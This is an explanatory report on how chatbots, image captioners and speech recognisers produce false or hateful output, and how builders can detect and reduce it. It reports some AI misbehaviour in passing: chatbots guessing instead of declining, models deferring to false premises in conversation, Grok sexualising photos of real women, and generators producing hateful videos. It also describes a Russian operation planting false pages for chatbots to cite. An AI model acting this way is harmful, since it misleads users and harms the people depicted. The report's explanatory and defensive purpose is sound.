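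Even a model that repeats its source accurately will give a bad answer if the source is bad. The errors in the *Washington Post*'s voter guides usually came from AI-written websites. Copilot's answer to the BBC described a bird flu vaccine trial in Oxford as under way, based on an article from 2006. Gemini used material from a satirical radio programme to answer a question about Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute.

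Some people plant false pages deliberately. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard tested chatbots on a made-up insult to Moldovans that a Russian influence operation had attributed to the leader of Moldova's parliament. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (July 2026) reported that chatbots were citing a banned source. Such pages do the most damage on subjects that few reliable sources cover. Many reliable sources cover ordinary voting questions, and 60% of the citations that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue collected on those questions led to government sites and about 25% to civic nonprofits.

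Limiting the search to approved sites keeps most planted pages out. The University of Maryland has built an election chatbot that answers only from official information, and its software deletes any link that isn't on an approved list. The tourist office could do the same because its subject is narrow, but the builders of a general chatbot can't approve every useful site in advance. An approved source can still be out of date, because official sites keep old pages online. A chatbot can also be accurate without citing mostly official sources. GPT-5.5 and Gemini gave the most accurate answers about voting, though only 38% of Gemini's citations led to government sites, compared with 95% of GPT-5.5's.

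Good sources can disagree too. As rescuers found more victims of the Myanmar earthquake, an article's victim count could be correct when published but out of date a week later. The Finnish broadcaster Yle found that chatbots often combine articles from different dates into one misleading account. Choosing the figure that appears on the most pages makes this worse, because it favours old figures. It is safer to have the model use the newest reliable source and give its date, or report both figures if the dates don't resolve the disagreement.

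### When memory overrides the source

In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all answered "Who is the Pope?" with Francis, who had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. The web contains twelve years of pages that call Francis the Pope, so the patterns learned in pretraining strongly favoured his name. Gemini also described Donald Trump's re-election as a future possibility while citing a White House page with the correct information. In the voting study, 36 of DeepSeek's answers were written as if the current election cycle were 2025.

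Stating today's date in the system prompt should help with errors of this kind, and so should an instruction to give dated passages priority over the model's training data.

An outdated answer can also come from an outdated page, which needs a different fix. To find the cause, the tourist office can copy its page about the mosque, change the visiting day to Thursday and give the model only that copy. If the chatbot answers "Thursday", it is following the page, and any outdated answers probably come from the search. If it still answers "Saturday", its memory is overriding the source.

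### Citations that don't support the claim

When ChatGPT named the wrong Pope, one of its citations led to the Wikipedia article about Yle, the broadcaster whose staff had asked the question. The link worked, but the page had nothing to do with the claim. The companion BBC/EBU toolkit distinguishes errors like this from invented links and from false statements about whether a source is available.

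Builders should track both citation precision, which is the share of citations that support their claims, and the share of all claims that have a supporting citation, because a chatbot can raise the first by citing only its safest claims. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, attaches one citation to each of eight, and six of those citations support their claims. Its citation precision is 6/8, or 75%, but only 6/10, or 60%, of its claims have support.

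A study for *The New York Times* in early 2026 looked at Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. According to States United, the study found that the cited sources failed to support 37% to 56% of the answers, depending on the model. An unsupported answer can still be true, but the reader can't confirm it from the cited sources.

### When the search finds nothing

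If the search returns nothing useful, the chatbot should decline to answer, but it often guesses. In the BBC/EBU study, the chatbots declined only 17 of 3,113 questions. When asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini cited no sources and called the idea a misconception, although two astronauts had spent nine months on the space station after their spacecraft malfunctioned.

Chatbots do better when a question obviously needs a lookup. When asked for the nearest polling place, which depends on the voter's address, ChatGPT mentioned the state's election site in 88.2% of its answers, compared with only 33.6% for other voting questions. Builders can use ordinary software to refer users elsewhere. The Maryland chatbot passes a question to a person when the retrieved text isn't sufficient, and the tourist office's chatbot could give a telephone number.

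### Checking an answer claim by claim

Software can check a draft against its sources before the user sees it. It splits the draft into separate claims, finds the passage that should support each one, and uses a classifier or a language model to check whether it does. The system can then delete an unsupported claim, rewrite it or search again. For example, if a source page lists visits on Sundays and the draft lists them on Saturdays, the check should catch the contradiction.

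Quotations are the easiest part of an answer to check, because software can search the cited page for the exact words. This search would have caught all three of Perplexity's quotations about the Birmingham strike. It wouldn't catch a correct quotation attributed to the wrong speaker, such as one by a Ukrainian minister that ChatGPT attributed to President Zelensky.

Judging whether a source supports a paraphrase is harder. As a judge in Google's FACTS Grounding tests, GPT-5 missed about a third of the unsupported answers and wrongly failed more than a quarter of the good ones. Suppose a judge with the same error rates checks 1,000 answers, 50 of them unsupported. It would catch about 34 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 260 of the other 950. Blocking every flagged answer would make the chatbot much less useful. Checking each claim separately limits the damage because a false alarm removes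 one sentence instead of the whole answer, though the error rates for single claims may differ from these. Even a perfect check only compares claims with the source, so it would pass an outdated claim copied correctly from last year's timetable.

### Rewarding careful use of documents

Developers can also train the model to judge when its documents are good enough. Rewards for right answers and abstentions already reduce guessing, but the simplest version treats every wrong answer alike, and every abstention too. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, adjust both for models that answer questions from supplied documents. Their reward for an answer is:

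- right: 1 − 0.5(1 − c)²
- wrong: −1 − 0.5c²

Here c is the model's confidence, measured as the average probability it gave to the tokens it wrote. A wrong answer scores about −1.41 at a confidence of 0.9 and about −1.05 at 0.3, so confident errors lower the score more.

To set the reward for abstaining, the software uses the model's other replies to the same question to estimate q, the probability that the model's answers to it are right less than half the time. The reward is 0.5(2q − 1). If the model replies eight times, with two abstentions, one right answer and five wrong ones, q is about 0.94 and each abstention earns about +0.44. With five right answers and one wrong one, q is about 0.06 and each abstention loses about 0.44, because the model declined a question it could usually answer.

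In tests with two models on three sets of questions, this training reduced hallucinations and made the models more accurate when they answered. It also cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 30.8%. As with earlier methods, the model learns nothing from a question if it abstains in every reply. The training covers only the answering step, so the model still depends on the documents the search returns.

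## How the failures carry over to images and speech

A visitor may send the tourist office's chatbot a photograph or ask it a question aloud. The language model is then part of a multimodal pipeline, in which one or more other models process images, sound or video before or after it. Each extra step can introduce new falsehoods and hateful content.

Builders use two designs for chatbots that take images or speech. In a chain, one model turns the picture or sound into text, for example by captioning the picture or transcribing the speech, and the language model receives only that text. In a joint model, an encoder turns the picture or sound into lists of numbers that enter the context window alongside the text tokens, and developers train the model on text, images and sound together. A joint model can use details that would not appear in a caption, but a chain is easier to repair because the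 builder can read the caption or transcript in a log.

A speech model that takes in sound directly can still behave like a chain that first transcribes the speech and then passes the text to a language model. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared two such speech models with chains built on the same language models. Ultravox was almost indistinguishable from its chain, while Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently from its own.

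### A ticket machine that isn't there

Suppose a visitor photographs the entrance of the Mill Road mosque and asks what to do before going in. The image captioner writes "a brick building with a ticket machine beside the door". The photograph shows no ticket machine, but many of the entrances in the captioner's training pictures had one.

The language model has only the caption, so it tells the visitor to buy a ticket from the machine. The visitor asks whether the machine takes cards, and the chatbot replies that most do but coins are safer. The context window then contains three references to the machine, one in the caption and one in each reply. If the visitor asks the price, the model is likely to give a figure such as £5, although visits are free.

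Checking the replies against the caption wouldn't catch the mistake, because the replies match the caption. Asking "Are you sure?" is unlikely to help either, since the language model never received the photograph. The software would have to run the captioner again or use a different one. If it also retrieved the office's page, the words "free entry" might keep the model from inventing a price, but the page is unlikely to mention that there is no machine.

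*IC3* (2023) describes a system that collects ten captions of one picture and has a language model combine them. In one case, three of the ten captions of a bathroom mentioned a cat that wasn't there, and the combined caption included it. Keeping only objects that appear in at least half of the captions would have removed the cat, but it would also remove small, real objects that most captions leave out. In another picture, the captions differed on what was on a plate, and the language model treated the conflicting guesses as separate objects.

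### When expectations override the picture

A joint model has the picture in its context window, but it has also learned from text which objects usually appear together. *Simple Token-Level Confidence Improves Caption Correctness* (2023) attributes invented objects both to misrecognition and to overreliance on these learned associations. For example, a model may mention a fork that isn't in the photograph because "fork" is a likely word after "a plate and a".

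An earlier mistake in the conversation makes false answers about images more likely. Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked models 4,973 questions about photographs. They asked each question once on its own and once after a false description of the photograph, presented as the model's own earlier answer.

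| Model | Correct, question alone | Correct, after a false description |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 77.9% | 20.0% |
| CogVLM | 75.2% | 2.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 71.2% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4V | 60.5% | 52.0% |

All 15 open models lost at least 31 percentage points, and larger versions generally did no better than smaller ones. When the false description added an object, the models accepted it almost every time. GPT-4V was much more resistant and sometimes corrected the description. It scored lower on the questions alone partly because it refused to answer about 12% of them. The researchers illustrate the danger with a visually impaired person who asks whether it is safe to cross a street. The model gives the right advice when asked only the question, but the wrong advice after it has described the scene incorrectly.

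Newer models have the same problem. *MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,992 six-turn conversations in which the user introduces a false premise at the third turn. Accuracy collapsed between the third and fifth turns, then recovered considerably at the sixth, when the user asked the model to look closely at the image again.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model still has the visual information but gives it less and less weight as misleading text builds up. That seems right, although a request to look again also hints that something is wrong, which could account for part of the recovery. Either way, the remedy is easy to apply, because software can automatically add an instruction to look again before any answer that depends on a picture from several turns back. This would not help the chain with the ticket machine, where the language model has no picture to look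 at again.

### Counting invented objects

The first widely used test for invented objects was CHAIR, which *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) introduced. It compares the objects in a caption with those that people have labelled in the photograph or mentioned in their own captions, and it produces two figures:

- CHAIRᵢ = invented objects / all objects mentioned
- CHAIRₛ = sentences with an invented object / all sentences

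If a two-sentence caption mentions a dog, a bench, a ball and a car, and only the car is missing from the photograph, CHAIRᵢ is 1/4 and CHAIRₛ is 1/2. A caption that mentions only the dog scores zero, the best possible result, so the test favours short captions. It also doesn't count mistakes about colour, number or position.

POPE, from 2023, instead asks yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a fork in the image?" *Paying More Attention to Image* (2024) explains that the objects come from three sets. The hardest set contains absent objects that often appear with the ones in the picture. The answers are easy to grade, but a model can pass POPE and still invent a fork when it describes the table in its own words.

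The multimodal part of Google's FACTS suite is much more demanding. Cheng and colleagues collected about 1,500 questions about photographs, charts and other images, many of which also require outside knowledge. For each, people wrote a list of relevant facts and marked the essential ones. A judging model passes an answer only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts neither the list, nor the image, nor common knowledge. These are some of the scores from December 2025:

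| Model | Covers essential facts | No contradiction | Accurate (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7% | 58.8% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.4% | 57.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5 | 59.9% | 64.7% | 44.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 51.1% | 39.2% |
| Grok 4 | 57.8% | 32.0% | 25.7% |

No model passed half of the questions, and the top three scores are too close to rank, given a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The two Gemini models covered more of the facts, while GPT-5 contradicted fewer. Gemini 3 Pro did much better than its predecessor on questions answered from memory, but no better on questions about pictures.

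The grading is strict. One model's description of an alphabet mural covered all four essential facts, including that two yellow letters spell "hi", but failed because it placed the artist's signature in white inside the mural, when the name is in black below it. Another answer, about a locomotive, is harder to call wrong. The fact list gives 1949 as the year the locomotive was introduced. The answer said that the model line dated from 1939 and that this locomotive was built in 1945. The judge counted both dates as contradictions, although launching a design and building one engine are different events.

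The judge also makes errors. It caught 78% of the contradictions that human raters had marked, but the raters disagreed with more than a third of those it flagged. The scores are therefore better for ranking models than for estimating how often a user will get a false answer about a photograph. They are also a year old and do not include the strongest models of late 2026.

### Phrases nobody spoke

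Speech recognisers can produce whole sentences that nobody said. The best-documented case is Whisper, which OpenAI released in September 2022. Fortune (2024) reported that it was part of some versions of ChatGPT and of Oracle's and Microsoft's cloud services, and that developers had built it into systems ranging from call centres to voice assistants.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) used Whisper to transcribe 13,140 short recordings in spring 2023. The recordings came from interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a comparison group. To find invented text, the researchers transcribed each recording twice and looked for passages that differed between the two transcripts and were longer than what the person had said. One speaker had said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript added text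 about softening butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added text about dipping something in egg wash.

Whisper invented text for about 1.4% of the recordings, and 38% of those transcripts contained something harmful. Some of the harmful text was violent. After a speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added a story about a "terror knife" and people being killed. Some was demeaning, as when a speaker described a family waving and yelling from a truck and Whisper added that this was "extremely barbaric". In other transcripts, Whisper made up names, illnesses and relatives, or ended by thanking viewers for watching, probably because its training data included online videos.

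Whisper generates text one token at a time, like a chatbot, but bases its predictions on sound. During a pause, the sound contains little information about the next word, so Whisper's predictions depend mostly on patterns in its training text. People with aphasia pause more. On average, 41% of the length of their recordings contained no voice, compared with 15% for people without aphasia. Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia, compared with 1.2% of the others.

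The true rate was probably higher, because the method misses any invented text that appears identically in both transcripts. The comparison with rival services, however, favored the rivals. Koenecke and colleagues found no similar inventions from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI or Rev AI, but they tested those services on the 187 recordings where Whisper had already failed. Including recordings where another service had failed would have made the comparison fairer.

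Word error rate, the usual measure of speech recognition, does not distinguish invented text from minor slips. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* that it is the number of wrong, extra and missing words divided by the number of words spoken. In a 400-word interview, an invented eight-word confession raises the rate by two percentage points, as do eight slips such as "a" for "the". A builder who transcribes medical or legal interviews therefore needs to count inventions separately.

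A system that transcribes speech can also invent hateful content. If it turns a harmless voice message into a violent one, an output filter or a moderator may act against a speaker who said nothing wrong. Koenecke and colleagues warn that this could happen to job applicants when software transcribes their interviews.

### What has changed in speech models

Whisper improved within months. When Koenecke and colleagues reran it on the 187 failed recordings in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. The drop is too large to be luck, because the same recordings had produced invented text in 83% of the earlier attempts. They also reran 250 randomly chosen recordings and found one new case, which is too few to show how much the overall rate had fallen.

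OpenAI has since released other speech recognisers. A December 2025 version produced about 90% fewer inventions than Whisper v2 in the company's own test with background noise and silence, according to *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025). OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) offers Whisper's users an even newer model, but recommends keeping Whisper for subtitles, which its successors don't produce directly. The new models also accept a list of expected words, and the guide advises checking that these don't appear in transcripts when nobody said them. For example, a tourist office that lists "Mill Road mosque" should check that the phrase doesn't appear when visitors ask about the museum.

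People still download the large Whisper model about 4.6 million times a month, according to Zolkepli's *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026). Given 42 recordings of an empty room, the model wrote words for 61.9% of them and something else, such as a full stop, for the rest. On music the figure was 97%. These rates are much higher than the 1.4% in the 2023 study partly because that study used recordings of people talking, with pauses, while nobody speaks in these.

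Speech recognition models from companies other than OpenAI also invent text, although Koenecke and colleagues had suspected that only OpenAI's did. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), whose title refers to whispered speech rather than OpenAI's Whisper model, tested other companies' models on noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR wrote text for 25.2% of the files and Funasr-ASR for 29.3%. A model trained to recognise uncertain signals wrote text for only 4.5%.

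Builders can also reduce inventions without retraining the recogniser. A voice detector can skip stretches without speech, and software can delete any phrase that appears on a list of common inventions, such as the one in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025). However, the software will also delete "thank you for watching" when somebody really says it. Builders who have access to the model's internals can steer its activity instead. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, cut inventions on non-speech audio from 86.9% to 27.3% this way, with slightly more errors on real speech.

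Fine-tuning on recordings without speech can also reduce inventions. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) describes retraining a small part of the model this way, and reports over 80% fewer inventions with no loss of accuracy on speech. But such training can have the same drawback as training a chatbot to abstain. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose training included recordings without speech, and found that it had learned to write less whatever the recording contained. It wrote words for only 16.7% of the silent clips, but it also recovered just 41.1% of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for the ordinary large model.

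Zolkepli therefore collected 40,891 phrases that Whisper tends to invent and had a speech generator read many of them aloud. The training data paired silence with an empty transcript and each spoken phrase with its words. In 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether they were trained on the spoken phrases, the model trained on them invented less in 31 pairs and recovered real phrases better in 32. The best model wrote words for one of the 42 silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the phrases. It still wrote words for 47.8% of real recordings without a voice, down from 99.9%, but those recordings were in the test because they had already made a model fail.

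Developers train many smaller speech recognisers on Whisper's transcripts, after filtering out text that Whisper made up. Zolkepli argues that this leaves the new model with almost no examples in which the right answer is to write nothing. Similarly, deleting every risky web page left language models without examples of how to respond to harmful requests.

### Recogniser first, or sound straight in

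A speech recogniser can change a question even if it never invents a sentence. If a visitor asks about Sunday and the transcript reads "Monday", the chatbot may give a correct, well-sourced answer about the wrong day. Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades*, found that a single wrong character in Korean can change the question. If the chatbot repeats the day in its answer ("On Monday the mosque is closed to visitors"), the visitor can at least notice the mistake.

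A joint model avoids errors from a faulty transcript but can get exact words wrong. In one example from *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), such a model correctly identified the type of request but replaced "rap" with "rock". The chain had a correct transcript and kept "rap". In other examples, noise garbled the transcript and only the joint model recovered the request.

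Studies disagree about whether joint models or chains handle noise better. Jung and Choi found that a joint model beat a comparable chain on noisy Korean questions, whereas *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* found that chains did better with background noise. The studies used different models, tasks and recordings, so neither result reliably predicts how a new system will perform. A builder would do better to record 100 real questions where people will ask them and test both designs on the recordings. The need to detect sarcasm or distress in a voice is not yet a reason to prefer a joint model, because the models in the second study retained information about how people spoke but did not use it.

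### Hateful content in image datasets

Image models learn from pictures paired with text from the web, usually the description that a page attaches to an image. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) examined LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million such pairs, and found racist slurs, pornography and images of rape. Searches of the collection for ordinary words connected with women, including words for women of particular ethnic groups, often returned pornographic pictures. A model trained on those pairs learns to associate the words with pornography.

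LAION's makers had kept only pairs of images and captions that an earlier model, CLIP, scored as a close enough match. This filter removes irrelevant captions but can also favour prejudiced ones. Birhane and colleagues tested CLIP on a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. A caption calling her an astronaut scored below LAION's threshold of 0.3, while one calling her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored above it.

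*Into the LAION's Den* (2023), by Birhane and other colleagues, used a hate-speech classifier to compare the text of LAION-400M with that of a later version containing two billion image-text pairs. The rate of hateful text was nearly 12% higher in the larger version. Removing pairs with unsafe pictures left hateful text behind, because an ordinary photograph can have an abusive caption. A developer has to filter the pictures, the text and the combination of the two.

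### Memes that are hateful only in combination

Words and a picture can be hateful together even when neither is hateful alone. The words "love the way you smell today" are a compliment above a picture of a rose and an insult above a picture of a skunk, and they can be hateful above a photograph of people from an ethnic minority.

Kiela, Firooz and colleagues at Facebook built *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) around this problem. For many of the hateful memes in their set of 10,000, they added versions with a different picture or caption that made the meme harmless. When only the picture changes, a classifier that reads only the words must give both versions the same label. Trained people classified 84.7% of the memes correctly, compared with about 65% for the best of the early models and 50% for guessing. The winning entries in the accompanying competition were more accurate than the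 early models but still much less accurate than people.

Systems that pass an image caption to a language model are especially poor at detecting hateful memes. If the caption reads "a group of people outside a building", it omits that they are Muslims outside a mosque, and the joke above them looks harmless. A model that processes the image and text together can connect the two, but it must also have learned the stereotype that the meme relies on. Image classifiers can miss new coded memes, just as text filters can miss new coded phrases.

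### Hateful pictures and videos on request

Image and video generators have made hateful content easy to produce. In July 2025 the American watchdog Media Matters reported that racist videos, apparently made with Google's Veo 3, had drawn millions of views on TikTok. That October, OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in its Sora app after users made disrespectful ones and King's estate objected.

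In 2025 the Anti-Defamation League tested video generators from Google, OpenAI and Hedra with 50 prompts for antisemitic, extremist or otherwise hateful material. The generators produced the requested videos at least 40% of the time. OpenAI's Sora 2 refused the most prompts, at 60%. Like the organisation's chatbot index, the test measures what determined users can get, not how often ordinary users encounter hateful material.

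Around the start of 2026, X users had Grok alter photographs of real women to undress or sexualise them. Policies differ on whether this counts as hateful content, but most definitions cover demeaning women because of their sex. OECD's *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism*, an AI-generated entry in a register of incidents, lists deepfake images beside antisemitic rhetoric among the harms linked to Grok. A text filter does little to prevent such images, because the request may be as mild as "put her in a bikini" and the harm is in the picture, which shows a real person who never agreed to it.

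### Making answers follow the picture

Developers can fine-tune a model on pairs of answers, one faithful to the picture and one not, but it is hard to make the unfaithful answer plausible enough. *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (2024) uses another model to spoil a correct caption by adding objects that often appear in such scenes, or by changing a number, a colour or a relationship. For a photograph of two people at a table with plates, the spoiled caption might add forks. Training then makes the correct caption more likely than the spoiled one. This teaches the model to avoid the errors that the other model introduced, and it requires a correct caption to start from.

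Another method changes how the model picks each word and needs no training. The software computes the probabilities of the next word twice, with and without the picture, and favours words that the picture made more likely. A simple version uses this score:

score = ln p(with picture) + w ln [p(with picture) / p(without picture)]

Suppose "fork" has a probability of 0.30 with the picture and 0.40 without it, while "spoon" has 0.25 with the picture and 0.05 without it. Ordinary generation would favour "fork". With w = 1, "fork" scores −1.49 and "spoon" 0.22, so the model writes "spoon".

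*Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (2024) tested a more elaborate version. It removed invented objects from 16–18% of captions and introduced them in 2–3%. When the correction was too strong, captions left out things that were in the picture, including a man and a van, because the text alone had already made them likely. The sentences also became less fluent. Zhong and colleagues used a related method on conversations that contained a false description and prevented a little over 24% of the resulting errors.

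Software can also check a finished answer against parts of the picture. It splits the answer into claims about which objects are present, what properties they have, and how they relate to each other. For the mosque photograph, the claims might be that there is a ticket machine and that it is beside the door. An object detector finds no region containing a ticket machine, so the software deletes both claims. In a chain, this is one of the few checks that could catch the captioner's mistake, because it uses the photograph itself.

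Detectors miss small objects and often recognize only a fixed list of categories. If the detector and the captioner were trained on the same pictures, they may also make the same mistakes. Checking regions of a picture also can't confirm facts that the picture doesn't show. In one FACTS question, a model given a picture of a South American butterfly correctly described its hooked antennae but named the wrong genus and placed it in Europe. A region check would have confirmed the antennae, but not the genus or the location.

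### Filtering the prompt and the picture

For image generators, as for chatbots, a filter can check the prompt, the result, or both. A prompt filter misses hateful pictures that come from harmless-looking prompts. A picture filter catches a caricature whatever the user typed, but if it doesn't see the prompt or caption, it can miss a picture that is hateful only when combined with that text. The builder should therefore give one classifier both the prompt and the picture, including any words inside the picture.

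If separate filters on the prompt and the picture each miss 20% of hateful requests, 4% get past both when the filters' mistakes are unrelated, but up to 20% do when both fail on the same coded symbols. If each filter also wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, the pair can block nearly 2%. A museum's request for an illustration of wartime propaganda is more likely than most harmless requests to be blocked.

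Video is harder to filter because the meaning may depend on the order of the scenes or on the soundtrack. Checking one frame per second would miss a slur in the audio, and a voiceover can make an innocent-looking clip of a crowd hateful. A filter therefore has to transcribe the sound, and the speech recogniser can add words that nobody said.

People who run a generator on their own computers can leave out these filters and undo much of the benefit of a cleaned dataset by fine-tuning, as they can with open-weight language models.
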